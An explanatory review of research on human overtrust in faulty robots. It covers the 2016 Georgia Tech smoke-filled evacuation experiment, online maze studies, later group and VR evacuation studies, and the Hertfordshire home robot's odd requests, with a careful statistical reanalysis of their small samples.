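# Overtrust in faulty robots: emergency instructions and odd requests

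## What overtrust in a robot means and how it is measured

Overtrust in a robot means accepting a risk because one overrates what the robot can or will do, or underrates the danger of relying on it. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known case, staged at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A robot lost its way while leading a person to a meeting room. A few minutes later, with the fire alarm sounding, the person opened the door onto a hallway full of smoke and met the same robot. It pointed away from the route they had taken in, and the person followed its direction.

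Concern about overtrust in automation predates guide robots. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition of trust still dominates the field, describes how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. The review also describes the opposite error, in paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Someone following a guide robot out of a burning building cannot correct it, as the ship's crew could have done by taking over the steering, and has to choose between the robot's directions and their own judgement.

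### Trust, risk and calibration

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that another agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) define it as the belief that another agent will act to reduce one's risk, held when one's outcome depends on that agent. They replaced attitude with belief and vulnerability with risk because they wanted a concept that a robot could compute with, but the two definitions describe much the same thing.

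Both need something to be at stake. If a person already knows what the robot will do, or loses nothing when it fails, trust is unnecessary. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, observe that certainty and control then take its place. Wagner and colleagues use the example of the trust fall, a game in which one player leans backwards for another to catch. Leaning back turns out better than staying upright if the catcher succeeds, and worse if the player hits the floor. Staying upright is safe whatever the catcher does. For leaning back to count as trust, the player must also think the catch is likely and recognise that staying upright was possible.

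Most people seem to use the word in this way. Wagner and colleagues gave 128 online readers short stories about situations with and without this structure. In 93% of 640 responses, readers agreed that the stories with the structure involved trust. For the stories without it, only 66% of responses matched the prediction that trust was absent, so readers sometimes saw trust in situations that don't meet the definition.

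In Lee and See's scheme, calibrated trust matches a machine's capabilities, overtrust exceeds them, and distrust falls short of them. A person can overtrust a robot by misjudging its abilities or intentions, for instance by assuming that an emergency robot must know every exit. A person can also judge the robot accurately but misjudge the risk of the situation, for instance by following a robot they know to be a poor guide because they think thick smoke is a minor nuisance. In *Overtrusting robots*, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues (2021) report a similar division, in which the person underestimates the chance that the robot will fail, the loss if it does, or both. They distinguish overtrust, the active assumption that a machine can do more than it can, from complacency, a failure to monitor a machine that needs monitoring.

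Lee and See also point out that people can trust one function of a machine and not another, which matters for any experiment in which a robot fails and people then obey it. If a robot goes round in circles on the way to a meeting room, people have evidence that it is bad at finding meeting rooms. It is probably sensible to infer that the robot is also bad at finding fire exits, but a person who doesn't make that inference has not simply ignored the evidence.

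### Compliance without trust, and trust without compliance

Compliance means doing what the robot asks or indicates, whatever the reason. It is easy to observe, and researchers have sometimes used it as a measure of trust. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) point out in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* that the 2015 University of Hertfordshire study, in which a home robot made odd requests of visitors, equated the two. Their own experiments show why equating compliance with trust is risky.

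Researchers asked people online to find their way out of two virtual mazes and to decide before each one whether they wanted a robot guide. In one experiment, a fast exit earned a bonus of up to a dollar. In the other, participants had to act as if they were in an emergency and "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds. Some robots guided people well in the first maze, and others guided them badly.

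People can comply with a robot without trusting it. In the bonus experiment, 60 people had followed a robot that guided them badly through the first maze. For the second maze, 42 of them chose the robot again, though 20 of the 42 did not report trusting it. Twelve of those 20 gave curiosity as their reason. Trust without compliance was rarer. Of 30 people whom the robot had guided well, five went on alone, and two of the five said they trusted it. They had no complaint about the robot and wanted to try the maze for themselves. Lee and See describe another case, in which operators trust an automated system and intend to use it but do not have time to switch it on.

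### Behaviour and questionnaires

Researchers therefore tend to take two measures. A behavioural measure records what the person does, which in the maze experiments was to use or refuse the robot in the second round, after seeing it work. A questionnaire records self-reported trust. Robinette and colleagues asked participants whether they had trusted the robot when they made their choice, and let them agree, disagree or answer that trust had played no part. They added the last option because some people in pilot studies took disagreement to mean active distrust.

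How well the measures agreed depended on the scenario. The phi coefficient expresses the association between two yes-or-no variables, with 0 for none and 1 for a perfect match. In the second round it was 0.42 when a bonus was at stake and 0.75 in the simulated emergency. Robinette and colleagues lean toward the view that people act on their trust once the stakes feel serious, but the stakes were not the only difference, because the emergency robot also had waving arms and a sign identifying it as an evacuation robot.

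When people's reported trust in a robot doesn't match their behavior, Robinette and colleagues suggest looking for a different cause depending on the mismatch. People who use the robot without reporting trust may have another motive, such as novelty. Those who report trust but then avoid the robot may be giving the answer they think looks good, which psychologists call social desirability bias.

Each measure also has a weakness. Behaviour is ambiguous, and *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) objects to treating reliance as trust because two people may rely on a machine in the same way when one rates it highly and the other rates it poorly. Questionnaires ask about trust directly, but people usually answer them after the act and may infer what they must have felt from what they did. After the simulated fire, 81% of participants indicated that following the robot meant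 that they trusted it, which Wagner and colleagues read as after-the-fact reasoning. The maze survey came close to inviting the same inference with the item "My decision to use the robot shows that I trusted the robot." Even a "yes" can be misleading, as when one participant who was counted as trusting a well-behaved robot explained in a comment that the trust was in its programmers.

The gap also appears with other kinds of automation. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on automation in general and found that people's trust in a machine and their dependence on it were, on average, only weakly correlated. In experiments that varied a machine's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. If the same holds for robots, questionnaire answers will be more sensitive than behaviour to changes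 in a robot's performance, and a study that uses only one of these measures can easily give a one-sided result. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) describes a similar gap among people who answered comprehension questions with help from a chatbot. The researchers who found it coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

### Making a robot fail on purpose

To study how people treat a faulty robot, experimenters need a staged error, a failure they make the robot commit on purpose so that participants will see it. Making the error obvious can be difficult. Robinette and colleagues tried several failures in pilot studies and dropped four. When the robot circled a small obstacle, it had to go round several times before people realised anything was wrong. When it circled a large area, one loop could take minutes. Some people followed the robot for more than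 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the goal was. When the robot got close to the goal and then drove repeatedly into a wall, participants did not understand that it was hitting the wall.

Two staged errors remained, circuitous guidance and incorrect guidance. In circuitous guidance, the robot reaches the goal only after detours or circling. In the mazes, it took about 90 seconds to reach the exit, compared with 30 for a robot that went straight there. In incorrect guidance, the robot leads or points to a place that is not the goal. In the mazes, this robot drove without hesitation to a corner with no exit and stopped. Of the 42 people who chose a failed robot again in the bonus experiment, six had not realised that it performed poorly.

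Virtual robots can follow a script, but researchers often run physical ones with the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants take to be autonomous. The simulated fire experiment used this method, which lets an experimenter produce a chosen error at a chosen point. It is also a form of deception, as Aroyo and colleagues discuss, and it makes calibration harder to judge. Calibrated trust matches the robot's real abilities, but a remotely controlled robot has no navigational ability of its own in the experiment. The fairest way to judge a participant's trust is to compare it with how the robot has performed in front of them.

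University review boards do not let researchers put participants in real danger, yet trust under either definition requires a person to believe that something is at risk. Much trust research puts money at stake instead. In the maze study, only about half of the participants ranked the bonus as their main motive, with the rest split between saving time and having fun. Robinette and colleagues came to doubt that small payments produce the sense of risk they wanted. They reported that the imagined emergency worked better. Several participants wrote that they had felt real pressure, though they were presumably safe at home.

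Smoke and alarms make an experiment more realistic, but the danger still isn't real. Some participants in the simulated fire explained the danger away as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Both groups were right, so it is hard to say that they overtrusted the robot by underestimating the danger. An experiment of this kind can at most show that people believed they were in danger and followed the robot anyway.

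### When following counts as overtrust

Before an act of following counts as overtrust, an experimenter would have to show four things:

1. The robot was unreliable at the task in hand.
2. The person knew it.
3. A better option was open.
4. The person saw that option.

The second condition is stricter than Lee and See's definition, which compares trust with the machine's capabilities and leaves out what the person had learned about them. By their definition, someone who trusts a faulty robot on first meeting it overtrusts it, even though that person may have judged the available evidence correctly. These experiments are puzzling because people follow robots they have watched fail.

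The last condition is the easiest to overlook, because an observer who knows the floor plan may think a person chose the robot over the exit when the person saw only the robot. Many participants in the simulated fire did not notice the emergency exit sign and attended almost entirely to the robot. Wagner and colleagues concede that people who did not realise they had a choice may not meet their conditions for trust. A poor decision made this way is still dangerous in a fire, but it is a failure of attention, and a brighter exit sign might help more than teaching people about the limits of robots.

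The maze experiments do better on this point because the instructions described the alternative. Before choosing, participants in the bonus experiment learned that people with a slow robot typically earned nothing and people without a robot typically earned about 50 cents. Someone who had just followed a bad guide therefore had a reason to go alone and knew that this was allowed. Six people chose the failed robot again because they expected it to do better in the second maze, where it failed in the same way. They come close to meeting all four conditions, though no more than a dollar was at stake. The people who returned out of curiosity do not, because they did not overestimate the robot. It is harder to classify the seven people who had followed the circuitous robot and said that it did better than they would have done alone. The robot did find the exit, and they may have been right that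 they would have done worse without it.

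## The 2016 fire evacuation experiment

In the maze experiments, participants could lose at most a dollar or the life of a character on a screen. Paul Robinette, Wenchen Li, Robert Allen, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner wanted to see how people would act in a real corridor with a fire alarm sounding. They reused a scenario from an earlier on-screen study, in which a robot guides someone to a meeting room, an emergency begins and the person has to choose a way out. Robinette ran the physical version at Georgia Tech as part of his doctoral research.

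### The walk to the meeting room

Georgia Tech's press release *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports 42 volunteers, most of them college students. Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, note that they received $10 each and did not know an emergency was coming. The researchers told them that they would follow a robot to a conference room, read an article and take a test on it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers also said they were testing how well the robot could guide people to a room. This gave participants a reason to notice how the robot navigated. It also made following the robot part of the job they had agreed to do, which complicates any claim that they later followed it out of trust.

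The robot had a red base with four wheels, a sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot" and two arms holding LED wands. The sign was dark on the way in. The team based the design on earlier studies in which people interpreted directions from several robots, shown in simulation, on video and in person. In the 2021 review *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner reports that a wheeled robot with a changeable display and more than one arm gave the clearest directions. If participants ignored the robot in the fire, it would probably not be because they couldn't tell where it was pointing.

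A hidden researcher drove the robot. In the main experiment, the robot took 13 people straight to the conference room. The other 13 had circuitous guidance, in which the robot led them into the wrong room and went round in a circle twice before taking them to the right one. This was a fairly mild failure, since the person still reached the conference room, just later than necessary.

Once there, participants filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article with the door closed, while the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial, non-toxic smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the same robot, now with its sign and red LEDs lit. It used its arms to point them to an exit at the back of the building. They had never seen this exit, and it had no exit sign. The doorway they had come in through had exit signs, and an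 experimenter was waiting there.

Staging a fire like this is difficult because participants who find it too convincing may panic and get hurt. Wagner's review adds that at universities, word that the fire is fake can spread quickly among potential participants, so researchers should finish the experiment within a few days and nights.

### Why the researchers expected people to refuse

People escaping from a building tend to leave by the door they came in by. Wagner's slides cite a 2005 finding to this effect from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and give the 2003 Station nightclub fire, which killed 100 people, as an example of casualties at choke points. People sometimes pass a nearby emergency exit to reach a more familiar entrance. When an alarm sounds, some leave very late or not at all. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, people were still at their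 desks six hours after the evacuation began.

One of the main arguments for evacuation robots is that they could spread a crowd over several doors by persuading people to use exits they don't know. The Georgia Tech group imagined teams of robots doing this in high-rise buildings. To be useful, though, such a robot has to overcome people's strong habit of leaving the way they came in. In the experiment, habit and the exit signs both directed participants to the front door, which they had used not long before, and only the robot directed them to the back.

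Half of the participants in the main experiment had also just seen that robot get lost. In the framework of Wagner and colleagues, the risk of relying on another agent is the loss a person would suffer if the agent failed, multiplied by the probability that it will fail:

risk = loss × probability of failure

Under the framework, a person relies on an agent if the risk is lower than they are prepared to accept. Watching a robot enter the wrong room should raise a person's estimate of how likely it is to fail, and a fire makes the loss from a failure much larger. The framework therefore predicted that people who had seen the robot fail would refuse to follow it. This matched the group's on-screen studies, in which bad guidance had sharply reduced the number of people who followed.

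### Who followed the robot

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost. "We absolutely didn't expect this," Robinette said in the press release.

The figure leaves out a few people. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) mentions two participants who never left the meeting room and two whom the researchers removed from the study. Excluding those who stayed in the room is reasonable, because they never had to decide whether to follow the robot. Still, "everyone followed" covers only the participants who entered the corridor and whose data the researchers kept.

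The back exit was also a real exit, so although the robot had been bad at finding the conference room, participants who went where it pointed in the emergency would have got out of the building. This could still be called overtrust because people passed up a familiar, signposted door to follow a machine they had reason to doubt. Doing so was risky and perhaps foolish, but it differs from following a robot into a dead end.

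The researchers then tried to find a failure bad enough to stop people from following the robot. They tested 16 more participants in three conditions, which the slides call "Broken Robot", "Immobilized Robot" and "Incorrect Guidance". Five people were in the immobilized condition and six in the incorrect-guidance condition, which leaves five for the broken robot.

In the broken and immobilized conditions, the robot visibly stopped working. For several participants this happened on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told them that it had broken down. This is much stronger evidence of unreliability than a detour, which might be a one-off mistake or an odd choice of route, because a person responsible for the robot had said outright that it didn't work. When the smoke came, most people in the follow-up conditions still went where the robot pointed.

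In the incorrect-guidance condition, the robot made its mistake during the emergency, pointing towards a dark room with no discernible exit and furniture blocking the way. This condition comes closest to a clear test of overtrust, because participants could see that the robot's direction was poor and could still go back to the front door. According to *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, most of them did not leave the way they had entered. Some went towards the dark room, but this majority also includes anyone who stayed where they were.

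A majority of six people is at least four. If it was exactly four, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would fail to go back is 22% to 96%. The condition shows that some people will follow an obviously bad direction from a robot, or at least not leave when they receive one, but it gives almost no idea of how common this is.

Robinette gave the outcome for all 42 participants in a radio interview, WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016). Thirty-seven followed the robot, two stood beside it without moving towards either exit, and three went to the front door and asked the experimenter what was going on. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, so the five who didn't must have been among the 16 in the follow-up conditions, where 11 (69%) followed it.

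The Christian Science Monitor quotes the researchers as saying they found only one way to stop people following the robot, which was to have it make errors during the emergency. But at most two of the six people who saw the robot point to the dark room could have left by the front door, so by Robinette's count in the interview, at least one person walked away from a robot in the broken or immobilized condition. The conclusion still holds if a robot that cannot move counts as making an error during the emergency, but either way the evidence for it comes from a handful of people.

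Several totals from this experiment are in circulation, and they answer different questions.

| Figure | People covered | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| 26 of 26 | Main experiment, both conditions | Following the robot |
| 37 of 42 | Main experiment and all follow-ups | Following the robot |
| 13 of 13 | People whose robot had not failed | Following the robot |
| 27 of 29 | People whose robot had failed in any way | Following the robot or standing by it |

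The last two figures come from Wagner and colleagues (2018). The 29 people are the 13 who had circuitous guidance and the 16 in the follow-ups. Wagner and colleagues' figure of 27 (93%) is one higher than the interview implies, because if three people went to the front door, only 26 of the 29 followed or stood by the robot. Neither account explains the difference.

A difference of one person matters less than whether to count those who stood by the robot as following it. Someone standing in a smoky corridor next to a robot that is pointing somewhere else is not doing what it indicates. They may be waiting for further instructions, or confused. If these people are not counted as complying, then by Robinette's count, 24 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail complied with it, or 83%. Robinette's remark in the press release that "all of the volunteers" followed the robot comes after a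 description of all 42, but it is true only of the 26.

### What the numbers can and cannot rule out

All 13 participants who had just seen the robot get lost still followed it, but a sample this small is less conclusive than it looks. If a share *p* of similar people would follow such a robot, the chance that 13 out of 13 would do so is *p* to the power of 13. The exact 95% confidence interval extends down to the value of *p* for which that chance is 2.5%, which is about 0.75. The result is thus compatible with one person in four refusing to follow the faulty robot. If one in ten would refuse, a group of 13 would contain no refusals about a quarter of the time.

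Combining the two groups raises the lower limit to 87%. But that assumes the detour made no difference, and the experiment was meant to test whether it did.

To compare the groups, one can use Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would divide the refusals at least as unevenly as the experiment did. If *k* people refuse and all of them are in the same group of 13, the two-sided p-value is

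2 × C(13, *k*) / C(26, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. Four refusals of the faulty robot, with none of the good one, would have given a p-value of 0.096. Five would have given 0.039, the first value below the customary threshold of 0.05. So more than a third of the people with the faulty robot would have had to refuse before the difference counted as statistically significant.

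How serious this weakness is depends on how large an effect one expects. Wagner and colleagues report that in the emergency version of the maze, a single failure by the robot cut the share of people who followed it by about half. If half of all people refused a robot after a detour and nobody refused a good one, an experiment of this size would produce at least five refusals about 87% of the time, so it would probably have detected an effect as large as the one on screen. If only one person in five refused after a detour, it would produce five or more refusals about 10% of the time. The result is fairly good evidence that the detour did not have as large an effect in the smoky corridor as bad guidance had on screen, but very weak evidence that it had no effect.

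Adding the follow-ups does not help much. Comparing the 24 of 29 people who followed the robot with the 13 of 13 who did gives a p-value of about 0.30, and the comparison mixes people who had seen a detour with people the robot was sending into a dark room.

The experiment also had a ceiling effect, which a larger sample would not have fixed. When nearly everyone follows both the reliable robot and the faulty one, their choice of exit can't reveal differences in trust. Someone who had lost some confidence in the robot but still trusted it enough to follow it would look the same as someone whose confidence hadn't changed. A finer measure, such as how long people hesitated, might have separated the groups. Wagner points out in a review that evacuees can start to follow a robot and then change their minds, and that records of their movements often conflict with what they say they did.

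The experiment also had no group without a robot. People's tendency to leave by a familiar door suggests that most would have gone back to the front by themselves, but nobody measured this in that building with that smoke. Smoke filled the hallway that participants had come through, so some may have wanted to avoid it regardless of what the robot did. This explanation is weaker if the route to the back exit was also smoky, and Engadget describes the robot as leading people through the smoke. If half of a control group had gone to the back exit, following the robot would be much weaker evidence of its influence than if nearly all had gone to the front.

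The experiment also had no group guided by something other than a robot, such as an illuminated arrow or a stranger waving them along. Participants might have followed either one to the back exit just as readily, so the experiment can't show that people trusted the robot more because it was a robot. An earlier on-screen study by Robinette and Howard, reported in *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, had 15 volunteers go through seven scenarios each, one of them without a robot, but the physical experiment had no such scenario.

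*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a later paper from Wagner's group, says the earlier work "definitely demonstrated" that evacuees tend to overtrust an evacuation robot, but acknowledges that many factors remained unexplored.

 

People do seem to follow a robot readily to an unfamiliar exit. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation (2023)* reports that 95% of participants did so in a later physical evacuation with 112 people. It is less certain that participants in the main 2016 experiment overtrusted the robot, because it was pointing to a real exit.

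### What participants reported afterwards

In another survey after the evacuation, most participants reported having recognised the robot's earlier mistake, according to Wagner and colleagues. This matters because a participant who thought the robot had simply taken a long route would have had little reason to doubt it. However, participants who noticed the mistake did not necessarily conclude that the robot would be bad at finding an exit.

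Few participants had noticed the exit sign, as Wagner's slides confirm, so they were much less aware of the alternative. They must have known about the front door, since they had come in through it, but most had not noticed that it was marked as an exit.

Participants gave the fire low scores for realism, although the slides mention a noticeable change on a scale of confusion. Someone who had seen through the exercise would have had little reason to feel confused, so the alarm may have unsettled even some participants who didn't believe they were in danger.

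Everyone followed the robot, whether or not they found the experiment realistic. Because of this ceiling effect, the survey answers can't be used to tell whether realism made a difference, as there were no non-followers to compare. The researchers raised the possibility that participants knew they were safe, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the study.

Eighty-one percent of participants indicated that following the robot meant they trusted it. This could be 21 of the 26 people in the main experiment or 34 of all 42. If it refers to the 26, five people followed the robot while a fire alarm sounded but did not indicate that this meant they trusted it, much like the people in the mazes who chose a bad guide again without trusting it.

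## Later evacuation studies: unfamiliar exits, groups and crowds

The main 2016 experiment put 26 people, one at a time, in a smoky corridor with only a robot to follow. Alan Wagner, by then at Pennsylvania State University, and the graduate student Mollik Nayyar later tested more people, both alone and in groups. They also used simulations to test whether people would follow the robot or a crowd running the other way.

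### A larger evacuation with a robot that had not failed

*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* covers 112 people who heard an unexpected smoke alarm during an experiment. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Participants received $50 and knew that the session would involve a robot. An experimenter introduced them to it at the entrance to an office floor, told them it would guide them to their task, and left. The robot, which an experimenter drove by remote control, led them to a room and gestured towards a cubicle, where they sat down to read. Four minutes later the alarms went off. The robot turned to the door, gestured towards it with its arms and headed for an exit farther away than the one they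 had come in by.

Both exits had signs, whereas the back exit in the 2016 study had none. Nayyar and colleagues don't mention smoke, so avoiding a smoky hallway probably isn't why people passed up the familiar door.

Overall, 95.28% of participants followed the robot. No whole number of people out of 112 gives that percentage, but 101 out of 106 does, so the calculation probably leaves out six people. If so, five of the 106 did not follow, and the exact 95% confidence interval for the share who would follow is 89% to 98%. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this interval suggests, because people in a group influence one another.

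The participants most comparable to those of 2016 were alone with a single robot that led them all the way out. Nayyar and colleagues report 14 such people, two of whom did not follow the robot. If these 14 are among the 106, 86% followed in this condition and 97% in the others. The gap could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.13), but it is a reason not to assume that the 95% rate applies to people on their own.

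These participants had not seen the robot make a mistake. Nayyar and colleagues describe no staged error, and the group's 2019 plans left robot mistakes out of the first physical experiments. Following a robot that has worked well so far to a real, signposted exit is not overtrust. The experiment provides a base rate for following but does not test what people do after an error. The best physical evidence on that question still comes from the 13 people who saw the robot lose its way in 2016 and followed it anyway.

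### Escorting and handoffs

The Penn State group compared two strategies. In escorting, which the researchers call shepherding, one robot leads people all the way to the exit. In a handoff, several robots stand where evacuees have to choose a direction, and each points to the next robot or to the exit. Nayyar and Wagner (2023), in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, placed three robots for the handoff along the route a single escorting robot would have taken.

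An escorting robot can match a person's speed and change the route on the way. Wagner notes that it must also avoid obstacles, move quickly and recognise whether anyone is still behind it. In 2021 Wagner knew of no escorting robot that worked outside simulation, which is one reason the physical experiment used remote control. Robots in a handoff need only reach a fixed point, and if one fails, evacuees may still see another. But people have to walk from one robot to the next without help, and in smoke or in a hotel with short, winding corridors, they may not be able to see the next robot.

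In the physical experiment, people waited about as long before leaving whichever strategy the robots used, but the whole evacuation took less time with several robots, so people must have saved the time on the way to the exit. This is probably because people can walk between stationary robots at their own pace, while someone following an escort can go no faster than the robot. Wagner's review had concluded from simulations that escorting saved more time.

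People often delay evacuating, sometimes to collect belongings. *Nudging or Waiting?* (Hu, Ryu and colleagues, 2023) simulated this in an on-screen school fire. Twenty participants had three minutes to get out and could earn money by picking up items on the way, but lost all of it if they left too late. One robot headed for the exit at once and came back only if it lost sight of the person. The other stayed close until the person pressed a button to start the evacuation. On people's first attempt, the robot that left at once was more effective at getting them out. By the second attempt, when they knew what to expect, it had no clear advantage. An experiment that records only which exit people use would miss this delay, since someone who gathers valuables for two minutes and then goes with the robot counts as a follower.

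### When a crowd runs the other way

People in a burning building may follow one another instead of a robot. Nayyar and Wagner tested this in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2019) with 480 people online, about 60 in each of eight conditions. A robot led each participant through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or with a staged error in which it drove in a figure of eight around an office. An emergency then began, with a 40-second countdown. The robot directed the participant to the right, by escorting or by handoff, and in half of the conditions a crowd of virtual people ran to the left. The two exits were equally far away and out of sight.

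The table shows the share of participants who followed the robot.

| Strategy | Crowd running the other way | No earlier mistake | Earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escorting | No | 75% | 60% |
| Escorting | Yes | 45% | 12% |
| Handoff | No | 27% | 19% |
| Handoff | Yes | 2% | 3% |

When people saw both a crowd and a handoff robot, 87% followed the crowd if the robot had made no mistake and 90% if it had. The chi-squared statistics that Nayyar and Wagner report imply that, with an escorting robot, 33% followed the crowd if the robot had made no mistake and 78% if it had. The rest went to neither exit, or their intention was unclear when time ran out.

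Joining the crowd was reasonable, since people running with apparent purpose may know where an exit is. Nayyar and Wagner acknowledge that the crowd gave participants information that the others lacked. But the virtual crowd was probably more decisive than a real one would be. It set off at once and at a fixed speed, whereas most emergencies begin with people confused and trying to find out what is going on.

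The robot's mistake also seems to have put more people off following it when there was a crowd. After a mistake, the share who followed an escorting robot fell by 33 percentage points with a crowd, compared with 15 without one. The difference between these drops could be due to chance in groups of 60, but it would make sense if people follow a doubtful guide mainly when they see no other. In 2016, people who had watched the robot get lost met it in a corridor with nobody to copy, and few of them had noticed the exit sign.

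These percentages predict poorly what people would do in a building. On screen, only 27% followed a faultless handoff robot when there was no crowd. In the physical experiment, about five people in all refused, so handoffs must have worked far better there. Wagner reports "mixed results" from the group's attempts to confirm its simulations with physical experiments. The comparison with a crowd has not yet been repeated physically. Participants in the physical groups heard the alarm together and received the same directions, which differs from meeting strangers heading for another exit. Nayyar and Wagner planned a variation closer to that situation, in which actors would ignore the robot in front of the participant.

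### Virtual reality

Virtual reality offers a middle ground between a computer game and a staged fire. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that begins with a real robot in a laboratory. Some participants meet a humanoid and others a less human-looking machine. They then put on a headset and see a replica of the room and the robot, which takes them on a tour of two university buildings. In the first building they explore freely, learn that they can leave by any exit, and lead the robot out through one they choose. In the second, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors, and soon afterwards a shooter attacks. The robot suggests hiding places and finally heads for a distant exit near the shooter, away from closer exits that other people have just used to escape.

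This is a better test of overtrust than the 2016 experiment because participants have seen the robot fail, know they can leave without it, and have practised doing so. Hiding from a shooter may be sensible, so the clearest evidence of overtrust would be participants following the robot on the last stretch. In a baseline condition, the robot announces that it will power down and does nothing more, so the researchers can see what people do without guidance.

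Holbrook and colleagues report that participants took the crisis seriously and behaved much as participants had in earlier physical studies, but they give no following rates. They were also adding suits that deliver electrical stimulation, so that a simulated injury would hurt. Participants would then face a real consequence, which a staged fire cannot provide.

*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* describes a fire scenario in which bystanders collapse in the smoke while the robot leads the participant away from marked exits. The researchers planned to compare behaviour in the headset with behaviour in a real building. That comparison is essential because the on-screen results for handoffs were far from the physical ones.

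### Models of how evacuees move

Nayyar and colleagues also used the physical experiment to build an evacuee model, which predicts how a person will move while following a robot. Cameras recorded the positions of the robot and the 12 people who followed it in the single-escort condition. The researchers used these recordings to train a machine-learning model to predict where a person would be a quarter of a second later. When they trained it on 11 people and tested it on the twelfth, its predictions were off by 9.9 centimetres on average. A person walking at 1.3 metres per second covers about 33 centimetres in a quarter of a second, so the model does better than assuming that people stand still, but the task is not very demanding. In a simulated building with a different layout and scale, the average error rose to 6.7 metres.

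For questions about trust, the more important limitation is that the researchers left out the two people who did not follow the robot, so the model of how people walk behind a robot can't show who refuses to follow one.

It will probably be most useful for improving simulations. Nayyar and Wagner suggest using it to estimate how long robots would take to evacuate a school, or to give a virtual crowd the movements of real evacuees so that it no longer runs at one speed to an unseen exit. They caution that how people behave after an explosion and fire is a poor guide to how they behave in a small, harmless fire.

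### Work by other groups

No independent group appears to have repeated the faulty-robot condition of 2016, and no physical evacuation study with a guide robot seems to have come out in 2025 or 2026. In 2021 Wagner knew of only one experiment outside his group's work that had tested a physical robot on human evacuees. In that experiment, Boukas and colleagues found that the robot led about 12% of evacuees to follow its guidance, far below the 95% in the work of Wagner's group. The set-ups differed too much for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that near-universal following may depend on the conditions Wagner's group created.

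Other researchers have mostly worked on different problems. *Robot Guided Evacuation with Viewpoint Constraints* (2024) demonstrates a drone that leads a person to an exit, both in simulation and in a real building, but the method assumes that the person cooperates. *Pedestrian-Robot Interaction Experiments in an Exit Corridor* (2018) reports that a robot driving across a stream of pedestrians slowed them down, and slowed them more when it moved faster.

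Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026), in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, argue that legal liability and problems of trust, including overtrust, largely rule out robots as guides, and that a robot should instead get out of the way. They had 56 people escape from a virtual hotel along a corridor containing four robots. Participants most liked robots that pulled aside, into a niche if there was one, and least liked robots that took the shortest path to the exit down the middle of the corridor. Zhou and colleagues left trials with physical robots to future work.

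## Compliance with odd, destructive or insecure requests

Several groups of researchers have had a robot make odd requests, such as asking people to pour orange juice on a pot plant, and counted how many people complied. A person gains nothing by pouring the juice, whereas following a guide robot in a smoky corridor is at least a way of trying to get out. Many people complied, though in most of these experiments the robot had not failed beforehand, and people refused some requests.

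### The Hertfordshire home robot

The best-known case comes from the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a realistic home for testing robots. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) reports the main findings, and the same team's *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* describes the procedure and what participants wrote afterwards. Forty people aged 19 to 60 took part, one at a time. In the scenario, each was visiting a friend to make lunch, but the friend was not home yet, leaving the participant alone with the friend's robot.

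In the correct mode, the robot first did what the participant selected and drove smoothly to its destination. In the faulty mode, it first carried out a selection incorrectly and occasionally moved in the wrong direction. It then made the same four requests in both modes. It asked the participant to throw away a pile of unopened letters on the dining table and to pour orange juice into a plant. Next it invited the participant to pick up the friend's laptop and look up a recipe, and finally it gave them the password to the friend's account.

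Participants rated the faulty robot as significantly less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Most people in both conditions followed the unusual requests. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) reports that 27 of 40 participants poured the juice, with similar rates in the two conditions. Retellings of this experiment tend to leave out that about a third of the participants refused.

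"Similar rates" is a weak finding with so few people. If 20 people met each robot and 27 of the 40 poured the juice, Fisher's exact test would have given a p-value below 0.05 only if the split was at least 17 to 10, a gap of 35 percentage points. The experiment could easily have missed an effect if the fault stopped one person in six from pouring. It did detect the drop in ratings, which fits Patton and Wickens's finding that a machine's reliability affects ratings more than it affects behaviour.

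The robot's faults also differed in how relevant they were to its odd requests. A wrong turn shows that the robot navigates badly, but it is little evidence of whether the friend wants the letters thrown out. Getting a visitor's selection wrong is more relevant, because the robot may have misunderstood the friend's instructions too. Participants who made that connection had a good reason to refuse, but a brief visit did not encourage them to reason this way.

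### What the visitors said about it

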